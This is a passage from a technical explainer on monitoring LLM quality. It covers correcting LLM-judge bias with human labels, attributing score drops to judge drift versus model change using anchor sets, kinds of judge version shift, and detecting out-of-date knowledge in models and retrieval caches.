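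The audit also had pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds. When a weak judge debated a strong one, accuracy rose sharply between the first round and the final decision. For example, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 paired with GLM-5.1 gained 24.3 points and reached 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so the weak judge may simply have adopted the strong one's answers. Pairs of strong judges gained five points at most. All these gains are uncertain, because the software counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened.

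### Correcting a judge with human labels

Adding more judges can't remove a bias they all share, but a small sample of human labels can correct its effect on the average score. Suppose a judge approves 86% of 10,000 replies. People then label 200 randomly chosen replies, and the judge approves 14 more of them than the people do. The judge overrated the model by 14/200, or 7 percentage points, so the corrected approval rate is 86% − 7% = 79%.

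This method is known as prediction-powered inference. As Dorner and colleagues write it, the estimate is

average judge score on the unlabelled replies + average of (human score − judge score) on the labelled replies.

The result is right on average, however biased the judge is, if the labelled replies are a random sample of the same traffic and the human labels are correct. The correction applies only to the average, so it doesn't identify which unlabelled replies the judge got wrong.

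The correction is uncertain because it rests on only 200 replies. If the judge wrongly approved 22 of them and wrongly rejected 8, which gives the net difference of 14, the 95% interval around 0.79 is about ±5.3 points. Using the 200 human labels alone would give about ±5.6 points, so the 10,000 judge scores add very little precision. A refined version of the correction weights the judge's scores by how closely they track the human labels, which narrows the interval to about ±4.9 points.

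That is still too wide to detect a small decline. If a monitor did this every month with 200 fresh labels, the smallest fall it could detect with 80% power would be about ten points. More judge scores wouldn't help much, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled replies.

Another approach is to estimate the judge's error rates on good and bad replies and use them to correct the approval rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two rates into its estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. This is useful if the judge is, say, reliable on short factual answers but poor on long explanations.

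### How few labels a weak judge saves

Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it scores can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit applies to any unbiased correction, however many judge scores are available. The reduction depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. With unlimited judge scores, the best method needs a fraction 1 − ρ² of the human labels otherwise required.

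To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy, and a judge, also 80% accurate, marks each answer by comparing it with its own. At best, the two never make the same mistake. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge then rejects all 200 wrong ones, but also 200 right ones, on the questions it gets wrong itself, so half of its rejections are false. Here ρ² is 0.375, so a job that would take 1,000 human labels still takes 625.

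Shared mistakes make the saving smaller still:

| Share of the model's mistakes that the judge also makes | Human labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 625 |
| 20% (independent errors) | 735 |
| 50% | 859 |
| All | 1,000 |

When the judge and the model it evaluates share all their mistakes, the judge approves every answer, and its scores contain no information. With this kind of judge, the saving approaches half only when both models are nearly perfect and make different mistakes.

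The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that people correctly label a random sample of answers. If the judge gives graded scores instead of a yes or no, a slightly weaker version of the limit holds. The proof also covers only one model's score at one time, so a monitor can still reduce labeling in other ways, such as by comparing two versions of a model on the same questions.

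The limit doesn't apply when the judge is clearly better than the model it judges, as when a company uses an expensive model to check a cheap one. But in Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, the judge saved more than half of the human labels only when one of the best models of the time judged a much weaker one. A company serving one of the strongest models has no better model to judge it, so it will need nearly as many human labels as it would without a judge.

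## When scores fall, has the model changed or the judge?

A score can fall because the model changed or because the judge did. The judge is also a hosted model, so its provider can replace it or its owner can edit its instructions. If either change makes the judge stricter, scores fall even when the model being scored hasn't changed. The most practical way to tell which one changed is to keep a set of old answers that people have already scored and have the judge rescore them at regular intervals. If its scores for those answers shift, the judge has changed.

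When scores fall, a team that wrongly blames the model may roll back a good update, while one that wrongly blames the judge may leave a real decline unfixed.

### Two kinds of judge drift

Judge drift is a change over time in how a judge's scores relate to the human standard they are meant to represent. The obvious cause is a change in the judge's weights or prompt. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. In all five pairings of an older and a newer model from the same provider, the newer one graded more strictly or more leniently, by up to 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. A school that switched judges between two years could see its average fall by 133 points with no change in the students' writing. Keeping the same version isn't always possible, since one provider restricted access to its model partway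 through the study, making it unavailable as a judge.

A good correlation with human scores doesn't rule this problem out. On the Portuguese essays, the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, although every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so subtracting 200 points from every essay's score wouldn't change the correlation.

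*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) also uses "drift" to describe an unchanged judge that agrees less with people because the cases it scores have changed. For example, instructions written for complaints about late parcels may work badly once customers start asking for gift ideas, where the main risk is stereotyping.

In one experiment, two small judge models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, scored 500 turns of online-shop conversations on a scale of 1 to 5. The mix of conversations changed abruptly after turn 214. At scheduled points, an automatic procedure revised the judge's prompt using human scores for earlier turns. In one setup, where a stronger model rewrote the scoring guide, the OpenAI judge's average error rose from 0.36 points before the shift to 1.10 just after it. The error was 1.33 after the next rewrite and 0.44 after the one following. The procedure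 had chosen the first of these rewrites by testing candidates on conversations from before the shift, which may explain why it didn't help.

The reported figures imply that the original prompt, left unchanged, would have had an error of only about 0.6 just after the shift. With that prompt, the OpenAI judge agreed with people better after the shift than before it on two of the three kinds of stream tested. Much of the drift in this experiment therefore seems to have come from fitting the prompt too closely to earlier cases. By the end of the streams, every method tested did better than the original prompt, but each had received an immediate, correct human score for every turn, which few real services could provide.

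The two kinds of judge drift need different tests. Scoring old answers again will detect a change in the judge's weights or prompt. It won't detect that an unchanged judge scores new cases badly, because the old answers don't include those cases. To detect that, people have to label a sample of current traffic.

### Scoring old answers again

In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li runs two monitors. The first tracks the product's quality. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a 30% sample to correct the cheap judge's bias, as human labels can. The monitor is an e-process, so the team can check the accumulated evidence of a decline at any time. That evidence tends to grow when quality falls more than 0.05 below its healthy level on a scale of 0 to 1. But this monitor uses the strong judge's scores as ground truth, so if that judge becomes stricter, the monitor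 may report a decline that never happened.

The second monitor watches the strong judge. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside an anchor set, which in the main experiments is 200 answers with fixed human scores. After every fifth live answer, the monitor picks an anchor at random and has the current judge score it. If y is the judge's score and h is the human one, the monitor records the gap

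g = (y − h + 1) / 2.

This puts the gap on a scale of 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the judge and the human agree. The baseline g₀ is the average gap at the start, so a judge that has always been generous doesn't cause an alarm. Each new gap then multiplies the evidence that the judge has become stricter by

1 + λ(g₀ − g),

where λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor chooses using only earlier gaps. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1. A second running total, with the sign reversed, looks for a judge that has become more lenient.

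Suppose the judge initially scores the anchors 0.05 higher than people do, so g₀ is 0.525. A new prompt then makes it score them 0.10 lower than people do, so g averages 0.45. With λ set to 1, the evidence grows by about 7.5% per anchor. Li tracks five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, in two directions each. That makes ten tests, so an alarm threshold of 10/0.1 = 100 keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 10%. The evidence reaches 100 after about 64 anchors, or 320 live answers, but takes longer if the gaps vary a lot.

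Li's rule combines the two alarms into one of three verdicts:

- **None:** neither monitor has raised an alarm.
- **Judge:** the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm, or at most W answers after it.
- **System:** the product alarm comes, and no anchor alarm follows within W answers.

W is called the guard window. If W is 300, a team waits for 300 more answers after a product alarm before blaming the product.

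The anchor answers and their human scores are fixed, so a decline in the product can't affect them. A lasting change in the gap must come from the judge's weights, its prompt or the software that runs it. When only the product has changed, the chance of wrongly blaming the judge is therefore at most 10%, however long the guard window is. In the experiments, this mistake occurred in 2 of 60 runs.

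This limit depends on an exact baseline. Li ran the experiments on stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. A live judge's scores vary a little between calls, so a baseline from a single pass will be slightly off. Over enough time, even a small error could trigger a false alarm, so it makes sense to score every anchor several times at the start.

### Why the anchor alarm must come early

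No similar limit applies to mistaking a change in the judge for a change in the product. When the judge becomes stricter, evidence builds up in both monitors at once. If the product alarm comes more than W answers before the anchor alarm, the verdict is "system", and the team looks for a fault that doesn't exist.

Li demonstrated this with a guard window of 50 and an artificial change that lowered the judge's scores by about 0.25. With 200 anchors and one check every five answers, all 60 runs correctly attributed the drop to the judge. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 answers, 48 of the 60 runs attributed it to the product. The anchors still detected the change, but about 300 answers too late.

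Improving the product monitor makes this problem worse, because misleading evidence against the product builds up faster when the strong judge scores more live answers. In another test, with the same 200 anchors throughout, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 3% to 33% as the product monitor became more powerful. A team that judges more live answers therefore has to check the anchors more often too, or use a longer guard window, which mainly adds time.

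### How well the method attributed changes

Li tested the method on two real changes to a judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each test stream had 1,200 answers from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with human ratings, and the change came after answer 300.

In the first test, the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the judge and scored answers slightly higher, by at most 0.07 on any quality. The method correctly reported a judge change in 60 of 60 runs, typically about 500 answers after it happened. With 50 anchors checked every 20 answers, it detected the change in only 4 of 60. On a second dataset, of summaries, the full anchor set detected it in 50 of 60 runs. These results show that anchors can detect a subtle change, but they are weak evidence that the method can tell a changed judge from a changed model, because the product monitor looks only for falling scores and a more lenient judge couldn't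 have triggered it.

In the second, harder test, the same judge received a new prompt with instructions to reserve the top mark for flawless work and choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered its scores on four of the five qualities by 0.04 to 0.15. The verdict was correct in 110 of 120 runs with a guard window of 300, and in 91 with a window of 50. On the summaries, where the new prompt lowered scores by 0.10 to 0.23, a window of 300 gave the correct verdict in all 120 runs. A bigger change in the judge is easier to attribute to the judge because the anchor alarm comes sooner.

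In half of those 120 runs the product had also got worse, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict for them too, because nobody can trust the product alarm until the judge is fixed. But a team that reads "judge" as "the product is fine" would miss a real decline. Where only the judge had changed, the HelpSteer2 verdict was correct in 57 of 60 runs.

When only the product declined, the method reported it in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on the summaries. In most of the failures, it missed the decline rather than giving a wrong verdict.

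The usual alternative is to rerun a z-test, a standard test for a difference in averages, on the most recent anchor scores each time a new one arrives. This test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams, and in 16 of 60 runs with a change, it raised an alarm before the change happened. The e-process raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams. A carefully tuned relative of CUSUM kept false alarms to 8% but detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs.

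The full method cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every live answer, or 68% to 71% with the longest guard window. Of the 64 points, the cheap judge accounts for 12.5, the strong judge's sample for about 30 and the anchors for 20. A version that cost 21% as much as having the strong judge score everything missed most declines in the product. These figures don't include paying people to score the anchors.

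Sunkavalli's study of other companies' models supports Li's results, which is useful because all of Li's judges came from the Gemini family. Having both versions of a judge score the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes in strictness, but detecting the smallest would take about 100.

### Changes of origin, order and resolution

Once a team knows that the judge has changed, it still has to correct the scores. Sunkavalli adjusted a new judge's scores to match human scores on the anchors, which reduced the false 133-point fall to 0.1 points. But the adjustment couldn't remove the judge's disagreements with people about individual essays.

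*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three ways a new version of a judge can differ from the old one. This invented example shows how five research proposals might score after each kind of change.

| Proposal | Old judge | Change of origin | Change of order | Loss of resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
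| D | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

A change of origin lowers every score by one point. Adding a point back corrects the scores, and anyone funding the best two proposals would pick A and B with or without the correction.

After the order changes, the best two are B and D. The average is still 6, so a dashboard that shows only the average would not show the change. No formula applied to the old scores can reliably reproduce the new ones, because two proposals with the same old score can get different new scores. The team has to score everything again with the new judge or keep the old judge.

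When the judge loses resolution, it gives every proposal the same score. Adjusting the scores can't recover the differences between the proposals, so the team shouldn't use this judge for the task.

Zhang and Yang express this as

s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b),

where z(x) is the judge's assessment of proposal x on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight given to each criterion, b is an offset, and g converts the result into a score. A new b changes the origin and a new balance of weights changes the order. If g becomes nearly flat, the judge loses resolution. Outsiders can't observe w or z(x), so they can identify the kind of change from the scores but not which criteria caused it.

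### Three upgrades compared

Zhang and Yang compared old and new versions of three open models on 348 proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions. They ran fixed copies of the weights, so no provider could alter a judge during the study. The table gives the results for the proposals outside the anchor set, with the shift measured in standard deviations of the scores.

| Upgrade | Shift in average score | Pairs of proposals tied under the new version | Top 30% replaced |
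|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 18% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 26% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 86% | 59% |

Newer judges were not generally stricter, contrary to a common belief. Excluding two commercial upgrades, only Gemma became stricter, and the 95% interval for its change includes zero. The commercial upgrades had opposite effects, with GPT-5.5 stricter than GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek's larger V4 model more lenient than its smaller one.

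The change in Qwen's scores was mainly a shift in their zero point. The average shift was about the same on the anchors as on the other proposals, so an adjustment can correct the average. But the best straight-line adjustment removed less than 8% of the variation in how much individual scores changed.

Gemma's average score shifted little between versions, but its ranking of the proposals changed. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the previous version on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. This was probably an improvement, because Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. Comparisons between old and new scores can therefore be misleading even when the new judge is the best one available.

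Mistral's scores stopped distinguishing between most proposals. The new version gave 93% of them the same score, although it still wrote specific reasons for each one, so someone who read only its comments would not have noticed the problem. When asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the model gave a normal range of scores when it reviewed code.

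The 59% turnover probably overstates the effect of the Mistral upgrade. When most proposals are tied, an arbitrary rule for breaking ties decides most of the selection. Also, 38% of the old version's top 30% changed when it scored the proposals a second time. In a later comparison, Zhang and Yang estimate that the upgrades caused 14 percentage points of turnover beyond this kind of noise for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

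They also tested whether the versions disagreed because one knew more about the research. Giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal barely reduced the gap, and irrelevant background facts had at least as much effect. The facts came from another model and left out most of the defects that reviewers had found, so an expert's briefing might still reduce the gap.

### Checking a new judge before using it

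Zhang and Yang propose a check that takes about 200 calls. Both versions score a set of anchors that includes clearly sound and clearly flawed examples, 48 in their study. The team then asks three questions in order:

1. Has the new judge lost resolution? If more than half of its scores are the same, or it barely separates sound anchors from flawed ones, the team shouldn't use it.
2. Has the order changed? If the two versions' rankings agree less than either version's own rankings do from one run to the next, the team should score everything again or keep the old judge.
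3. Has only the origin changed? If more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions differ, the team should adjust the scores using the anchors.

About 24 anchors were usually enough when the new judge worked properly. With a random mix instead of a planned one, small sets often lacked either sound examples or flawed ones, so the first question couldn't be answered.

The authors set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tested them on the GPT and DeepSeek upgrades. They report that the check's recommendation to adjust the scores was correct both times. But the two GPT versions' rankings correlated at 0.85, below the 0.89 and 0.92 that each version achieved with itself, so by the second question the team should have scored everything again. All three open upgrades also fail that question, including Qwen's, which the paper treats as mainly a change of origin. The first question is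 the most convincing part of the check, while the second may be so strict that almost any upgrade would fail it.

The anchors also gave poor estimates of the size of some shifts. For Gemma, the average shift was 0.30 on the anchors and 0.11 on the other proposals. For GPT, it was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the others, and accept-or-reject decisions differed for 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the others. Adjusting the old scores with the anchors reduced that 33% to 19%. When a small check gives a result close to a threshold, it's worth scoring a larger sample of ordinary cases before switching.

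### Judge problems that anchors miss

Anchors can only reveal changes in how a judge scores the kinds of answer they include. A team that used Mistral to score research proposals but tested it on code would have seen a shift towards leniency but no collapse. Li's method has a related weakness because it pools anchors from all topics. If a judge becomes stricter only about programming answers, the anchors from other topics dilute the evidence. Separate anchor sets for each topic would help, but they need more human labels and more judging.

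When a fixed judge is less accurate on new kinds of request, the problem is harder to detect because its scores on the anchors don't change. If the judge scores the new answers too harshly, the product alarm goes off and *Who Drifted*'s rule returns the verdict "system". If it scores them too generously, neither alarm may go off even though the answers have got worse. A team therefore needs regular human labels on a sample of live traffic, as well as its anchors.

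Even when the verdict is "judge", the product may also have declined. After repairing or replacing the judge, the team should use it to rescore recent live answers and answers from before the alarm. Any decline that remains is more likely to be real. None of these four preprints studied a live service through an unannounced change of judge, so we don't know how often the verdicts would be right in that situation.

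The human scores can also go out of date. A company may change its policy on what counts as a good answer, or an anchor answer that was correct when people scored it may become false. If the provider then updates the judge with newer facts, the judge may rightly mark that answer down and set off the anchor alarm. Li recommends having people relabel the anchors periodically. For factual anchors, they would also need to check that the answers are still true.

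## How can out-of-date knowledge be detected in a model?

The most dependable way to find outdated knowledge is to ask a model questions about specific dates and compare its answers with a record of what was true at the time. This works on any model, but somebody has to keep the record current. People who have the model's weights can also train a small detector on its internal activity. In small open models, such a detector identified facts that had changed since training far better than measures of the model's confidence did.

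### Outdated answers and invented ones

A question such as who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain has a series of correct answers, each with a start date and an end date. Elbadry and colleagues took these timelines from Wikidata, a public database, for 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners. They then asked six small open models 3,511 questions, each naming a year.

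Checking a name against a timeline of correct answers shows whether it is outdated or invented, because an invented name doesn't appear on the timeline. Some outdated names were already wrong at the model's cutoff. For example, when asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama-2-7B-Chat named Tuchel, who had left before the model's September 2022 cutoff.

In total, the six models in the paper gave 2,989 wrong answers about facts that had changed. About 72% of these were invented and 28% were outdated. Slightly more than half of the outdated answers were already wrong at the model's training cutoff, because the person named had left the post by then. A current document can correct an outdated answer, but a model that invents a name may never have learned the fact.

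The stored answers used to test a model can also go out of date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports an audit of test questions drawn from Wikidata, in which about 75% of those about company headquarters had stale answers. Wikidata still placed Roku in Los Gatos, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019, so a model that gave the right city would have been marked wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) guards against this by comparing both the stored answer and the model's answer with one newly retrieved from the internet.

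### Why the stated cutoff can mislead

Providers often publish a knowledge cutoff, but a model may know little about the months just before it. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) defined a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version the model matches best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well each model predicted the text of each version. The RedPajama models were trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but they predicted the 2019 versions best.

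Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps to two causes. New crawls of the web contain a lot of old text, including old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The software developers use to remove duplicates also misses copies that differ slightly. A model may therefore train on many old versions of an article and only one new version.

This method needs the probabilities a model assigns to existing text, which outsiders usually can't get from a commercial service. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead asks 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. Another model marks each answer from 0 to 2, and a statistical program looks for dates when the average mark suddenly drops. The table compares the results with the provider's stated cutoff and with the date the model gives when asked.

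| Model | Provider's date | Model's own answer | Detected drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

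Asking a model for its own knowledge cutoff is a poor test of how current its knowledge is. When tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave a date almost three years before the official one. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

At least eleven models from nine companies have a drop between 19 and 26 February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with two drops may have gone through separate stages of training, but a shared cause seems more likely for the February drop, such as harder questions from that point on. It makes sense to test several models on the same questions before attributing a drop to one model's training.

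Refusals also make a drop in scores harder to interpret. After its last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of questions, so its low scores could partly reflect training to decline rather than missing knowledge. By contrast, gpt-oss-120b declined only 32%, so it usually tried to answer questions about events it probably hadn't learned about.

### Fresh questions, with and without search

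A fixed set of questions gets easier as newer models learn the answers. FreshQA, a set of 600 questions, updates its answers but not its questions. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 got 72% of them right without web search. The LiveNewsBench benchmark replaces its questions every quarter. A model drafts each question from several recent news articles about one event, and a person checks 200 of the questions. GPT-5.2 got 21.5% right without search on questions about November and December 2025.

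The next table gives accuracy on those 200 questions. In the middle column, every model used the same search software, with up to five searches and five page visits.

| Model | No search | Same search software | Provider's own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% | not tested |

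Search helps a great deal, but how much it helps depends on the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did less than half as well with Anthropic's own search service, and Zhang and colleagues could only speculate about why. A monitor therefore has to test a model with the search tool its customers use.

Models without search still score above zero because they can guess. When asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, many correctly inferred that it was the CIA. A few correct answers about recent events are therefore weak evidence of recent knowledge.

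LiveNewsBench also leaves out questions whose answers may change later. It tests whether a model can find a new fact, which is easier than replacing an old one it has learned. For facts that change, someone has to decide how often to check the answers. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts questions by how often their answers change and by whether that rate depends on circumstances. A monitor could use these labels to recheck fast-changing answers more often.

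### Models that know the new answer but give the old one

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts and merged most of its wards, the smallest units. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) used this reform to test 67 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Official tables give the old and new answer for every ward. Hòa Hiệp, for example, moved from the province of Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu to Ho Chi Minh City. Places the reform did not change serve as a control.

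Phan and Nguyen asked each question three ways: plainly, with a date ("as of" a given month), and with a mention of the 2025 reorganisation. At least 20 models knew about the reorganisation, meaning they gave the new province for at least half of the affected wards when the question mentioned it. But 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the plain questions. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 52%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 51% and Grok-4.7 for 41%. Adding only a date raised this rate to 100% for six of the 20 models.

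Asking questions both with and without a mention of the reorganisation separates missing knowledge from knowledge that a model has but doesn't use by default. Plain questions alone would make it look as if most of these models had never learned of the reorganisation. Always mentioning it would lead to an overestimate of how well the models answer a user who types in an old address.

Telling a model today's date in its system prompt often doesn't stop it from giving outdated answers. With reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of addresses. Putting the date in the question worked better, and when reasoning was also on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. These follow-up tests used 80 addresses and a single run each. Adding a date also led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to place some unaffected wards in a neighbouring province, which lowered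 their accuracy on those wards by 18 to 21 points.

One objection is that the plain questions name a district that no longer exists, so a model might reasonably give the old province. Phan and Nguyen tested this by asking about wards under their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first 85% to 93% of the time, so the objection seems right for them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

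The reform is one event in one country, but there is some evidence of the same behaviour elsewhere. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open models on changes of office-holder. As Phan and Nguyen summarise it, the models preferred the old holder in 4% to 10% of cases where they could still recall the new one, and adding a date corrected 61% to 81% of those errors.

### Reading knowledge drift from a model's internal activity

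As a model produces an answer, each of its layers represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers. Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple detector that computes

score = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of numbers from one layer, w gives each number a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. They labelled each question by whether the correct answer had changed since the model's cutoff, fitted the weights to most of the facts, and tested the probe on the rest.

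A fact can only have changed since the cutoff if the question is about a later year, so a probe could do well from the year alone. To control for this, Elbadry and colleagues retrained and retested the probe on only questions about years after the cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | AUROC, all years | AUROC, later years only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 0.975 | 0.951 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.973 | 0.929 |
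| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.959 | 0.932 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.854 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.825 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.942 | 0.844 |

The control lowers the scores by 0.07 on average, but it probably doesn't remove the whole effect of the year. For a model with a 2022 cutoff, a fact has had longer to change by 2026 than by 2024, so the year is still a useful clue. The three models with the latest cutoffs, whose questions cover the fewest later years, also have the lowest scores, though having fewer examples to learn from could also explain their low scores.

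The probe works even though a model can't have learned about changes that happened after its training. Elbadry and colleagues think the probe measures how strongly several remembered names compete to be the answer. It might also pick up general patterns, such as football clubs changing coaches more often than companies change owners. A classifier given only the words of each question would show how much of the probe's accuracy such patterns could explain.

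A second probe separated outdated names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99, although Qwen gave only 18 outdated answers of the type tested. The models themselves seem to make little use of the drift signal. Removing it from Llama 2's internal activity changed none of 300 answers.

### Identical questions, different cutoffs

Elbadry and colleagues also gave two models the same questions about facts that had changed between their cutoffs. Only the older model's knowledge was out of date, so its probe should give the higher score, and it did with a probability of 0.975 to 0.998 across twelve pairs of models. Since the questions were the same, Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the probe measures each model's knowledge.

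This is good evidence that the question alone doesn't determine the score, but it is weaker than it looks. Each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff. If one probe learned to flag years after 2022 and the other years after 2024, they would score the same 2023 question differently without detecting anything about the fact itself. One comparison also used 985 questions, but the held-out fifth of the data would contain only about 700, so the probes had probably been trained on some of them. A repeat of the test using only unseen facts from years after both cutoffs would be more convincing.

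### Are other methods blind to knowledge drift?

The methods based on uncertainty or correctness scored close to chance (0.49 to 0.57) at detecting changed facts. They included the spread of the model's token probabilities, disagreement among repeated answers, and probes designed to detect false statements. Elbadry and colleagues argue that such methods inherently cannot detect drift, because a model represents drift along a direction nearly at right angles to correctness and uncertainty.

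These methods are likely to struggle because a model that has firmly learned the name of last year's coach will repeat it every time. Indeed, 31% of the outdated answers had higher confidence than the typical correct answer. But "blind by construction" is too strong, because in one of the paper's own figures, a correctness score distinguished changed facts from unchanged ones in Mistral 7B with an AUROC of 0.71. On Gemma 2 2B, a probe for uncertainty reached 0.75, though with a wide margin of error.

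The geometric argument is also weaker than it seems, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Removing ten directions related to uncertainty changed the drift probe's AUROC by at most 0.007. The probe can therefore work without those directions, but they might still contain some information about drift.

Uncertainty, measured as average entropy, was higher for outdated answers (1.99) than for correct answers about unchanged facts (1.12), and highest for invented answers (2.93). The AUROCs were probably near chance because the models also got many unchanged facts wrong. These errors made up 50% to 84% of all answers, depending on the model, and a model can be as unsure about these facts as about changed ones. Uncertainty may therefore help to find answers that need checking, even though it can't show whether a fact has changed.

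The probe needs hundreds of labelled examples and access to the model's weights, so a provider could use it on a closed model but a customer couldn't. Elbadry and colleagues tested it only on models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and on four kinds of fact with clear dates. It's unclear whether it would work on the largest current models, or on gradual changes such as a shift in medical opinion.

### When search returns stale information

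A model that looks up its answers depends less on what it learned in training, but the documents it finds may be out of date too. Many systems also keep a cache, a copy of data that is faster to read than the original. If nobody refreshes the cache, the model can read it correctly and still give an outdated answer.

*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tests for out-of-date knowledge using a simulated company whose staff, software licences and prices change from day to day. A log records every change, so the correct answer for any date is known. A model's wrong answer counts as a freshness error if it would have been right when the system last refreshed the data, and as a reasoning error otherwise.

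The system normally refreshed user records and licence assignments every day, prices every week and contract terms every 30 days. After 28 days, 4 of 180 answers were freshness errors. Without refreshing, there were 45, and overall accuracy fell from 65.0% to 36.7%. The model was the same throughout, so someone tracking only accuracy could easily have blamed it for a fault in the cache.

After one day, there were seven freshness errors with or without refreshing, because little of the data had had time to go out of date. At 28 days without refreshing, prices caused 20 of the 45 errors, user records 15 and licence assignments 10. Contract terms were just as old but caused none, because contracts rarely changed. The risk therefore depends on how fast the data change as well as how old they are. Singh and colleagues recommend recording when each kind of data was last refreshed, so that an operator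 can spot stale data without querying the model. Their data are synthetic and they tested only one model, so error rates may be quite different in a real company.

A model can still give outdated answers after new documents are added if the old ones remain. Phan and Nguyen gave models an old and a new passage about the same Vietnamese place, where a reform had made the old one outdated. Seven small models that didn't know about the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time, and labelling each passage with its date reduced this by at most four percentage points. Five models that did know about it gave outdated answers 5% of the time or less, though most of them were also larger. Claude Haiku 5.5's rate rose to 16% when the new passage was a Wikipedia extract and the old one a short standard text. Where possible, removing superseded documents from the search index is safer than relying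 on the model to choose the right one.

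## Can a judge recognise an outdated answer?

A judge can recognise most outdated answers if it is given the current facts and follows them. From memory alone, it can't recognise an answer that went out of date after its own training, and it may mark the correct new answer wrong.

Asked to grade answers about who governs Pennsylvania, a judge whose training data stop in 2022 will mark "Wolf" right and "Shapiro" wrong. If the model under test has a similar cutoff, it will also answer "Wolf", and nobody will notice the mistake.

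An improvement can then look like a decline, as with other mistakes that a judge and a model share. Suppose a monitor asks a model who holds each of 1,000 offices, 100 of which have changed hands since the judge's cutoff. At first the model names the old holder in all 100 cases. After an update, it names the new holder in 80 of them. Its accuracy has risen by eight points, but a judge working from memory reports a fall of eight points. A monitor has to keep the same judge for its scores to be comparable, and the longer it keeps that judge, the more facts will have changed since the judge's cutoff.

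### Judging a new fact from memory

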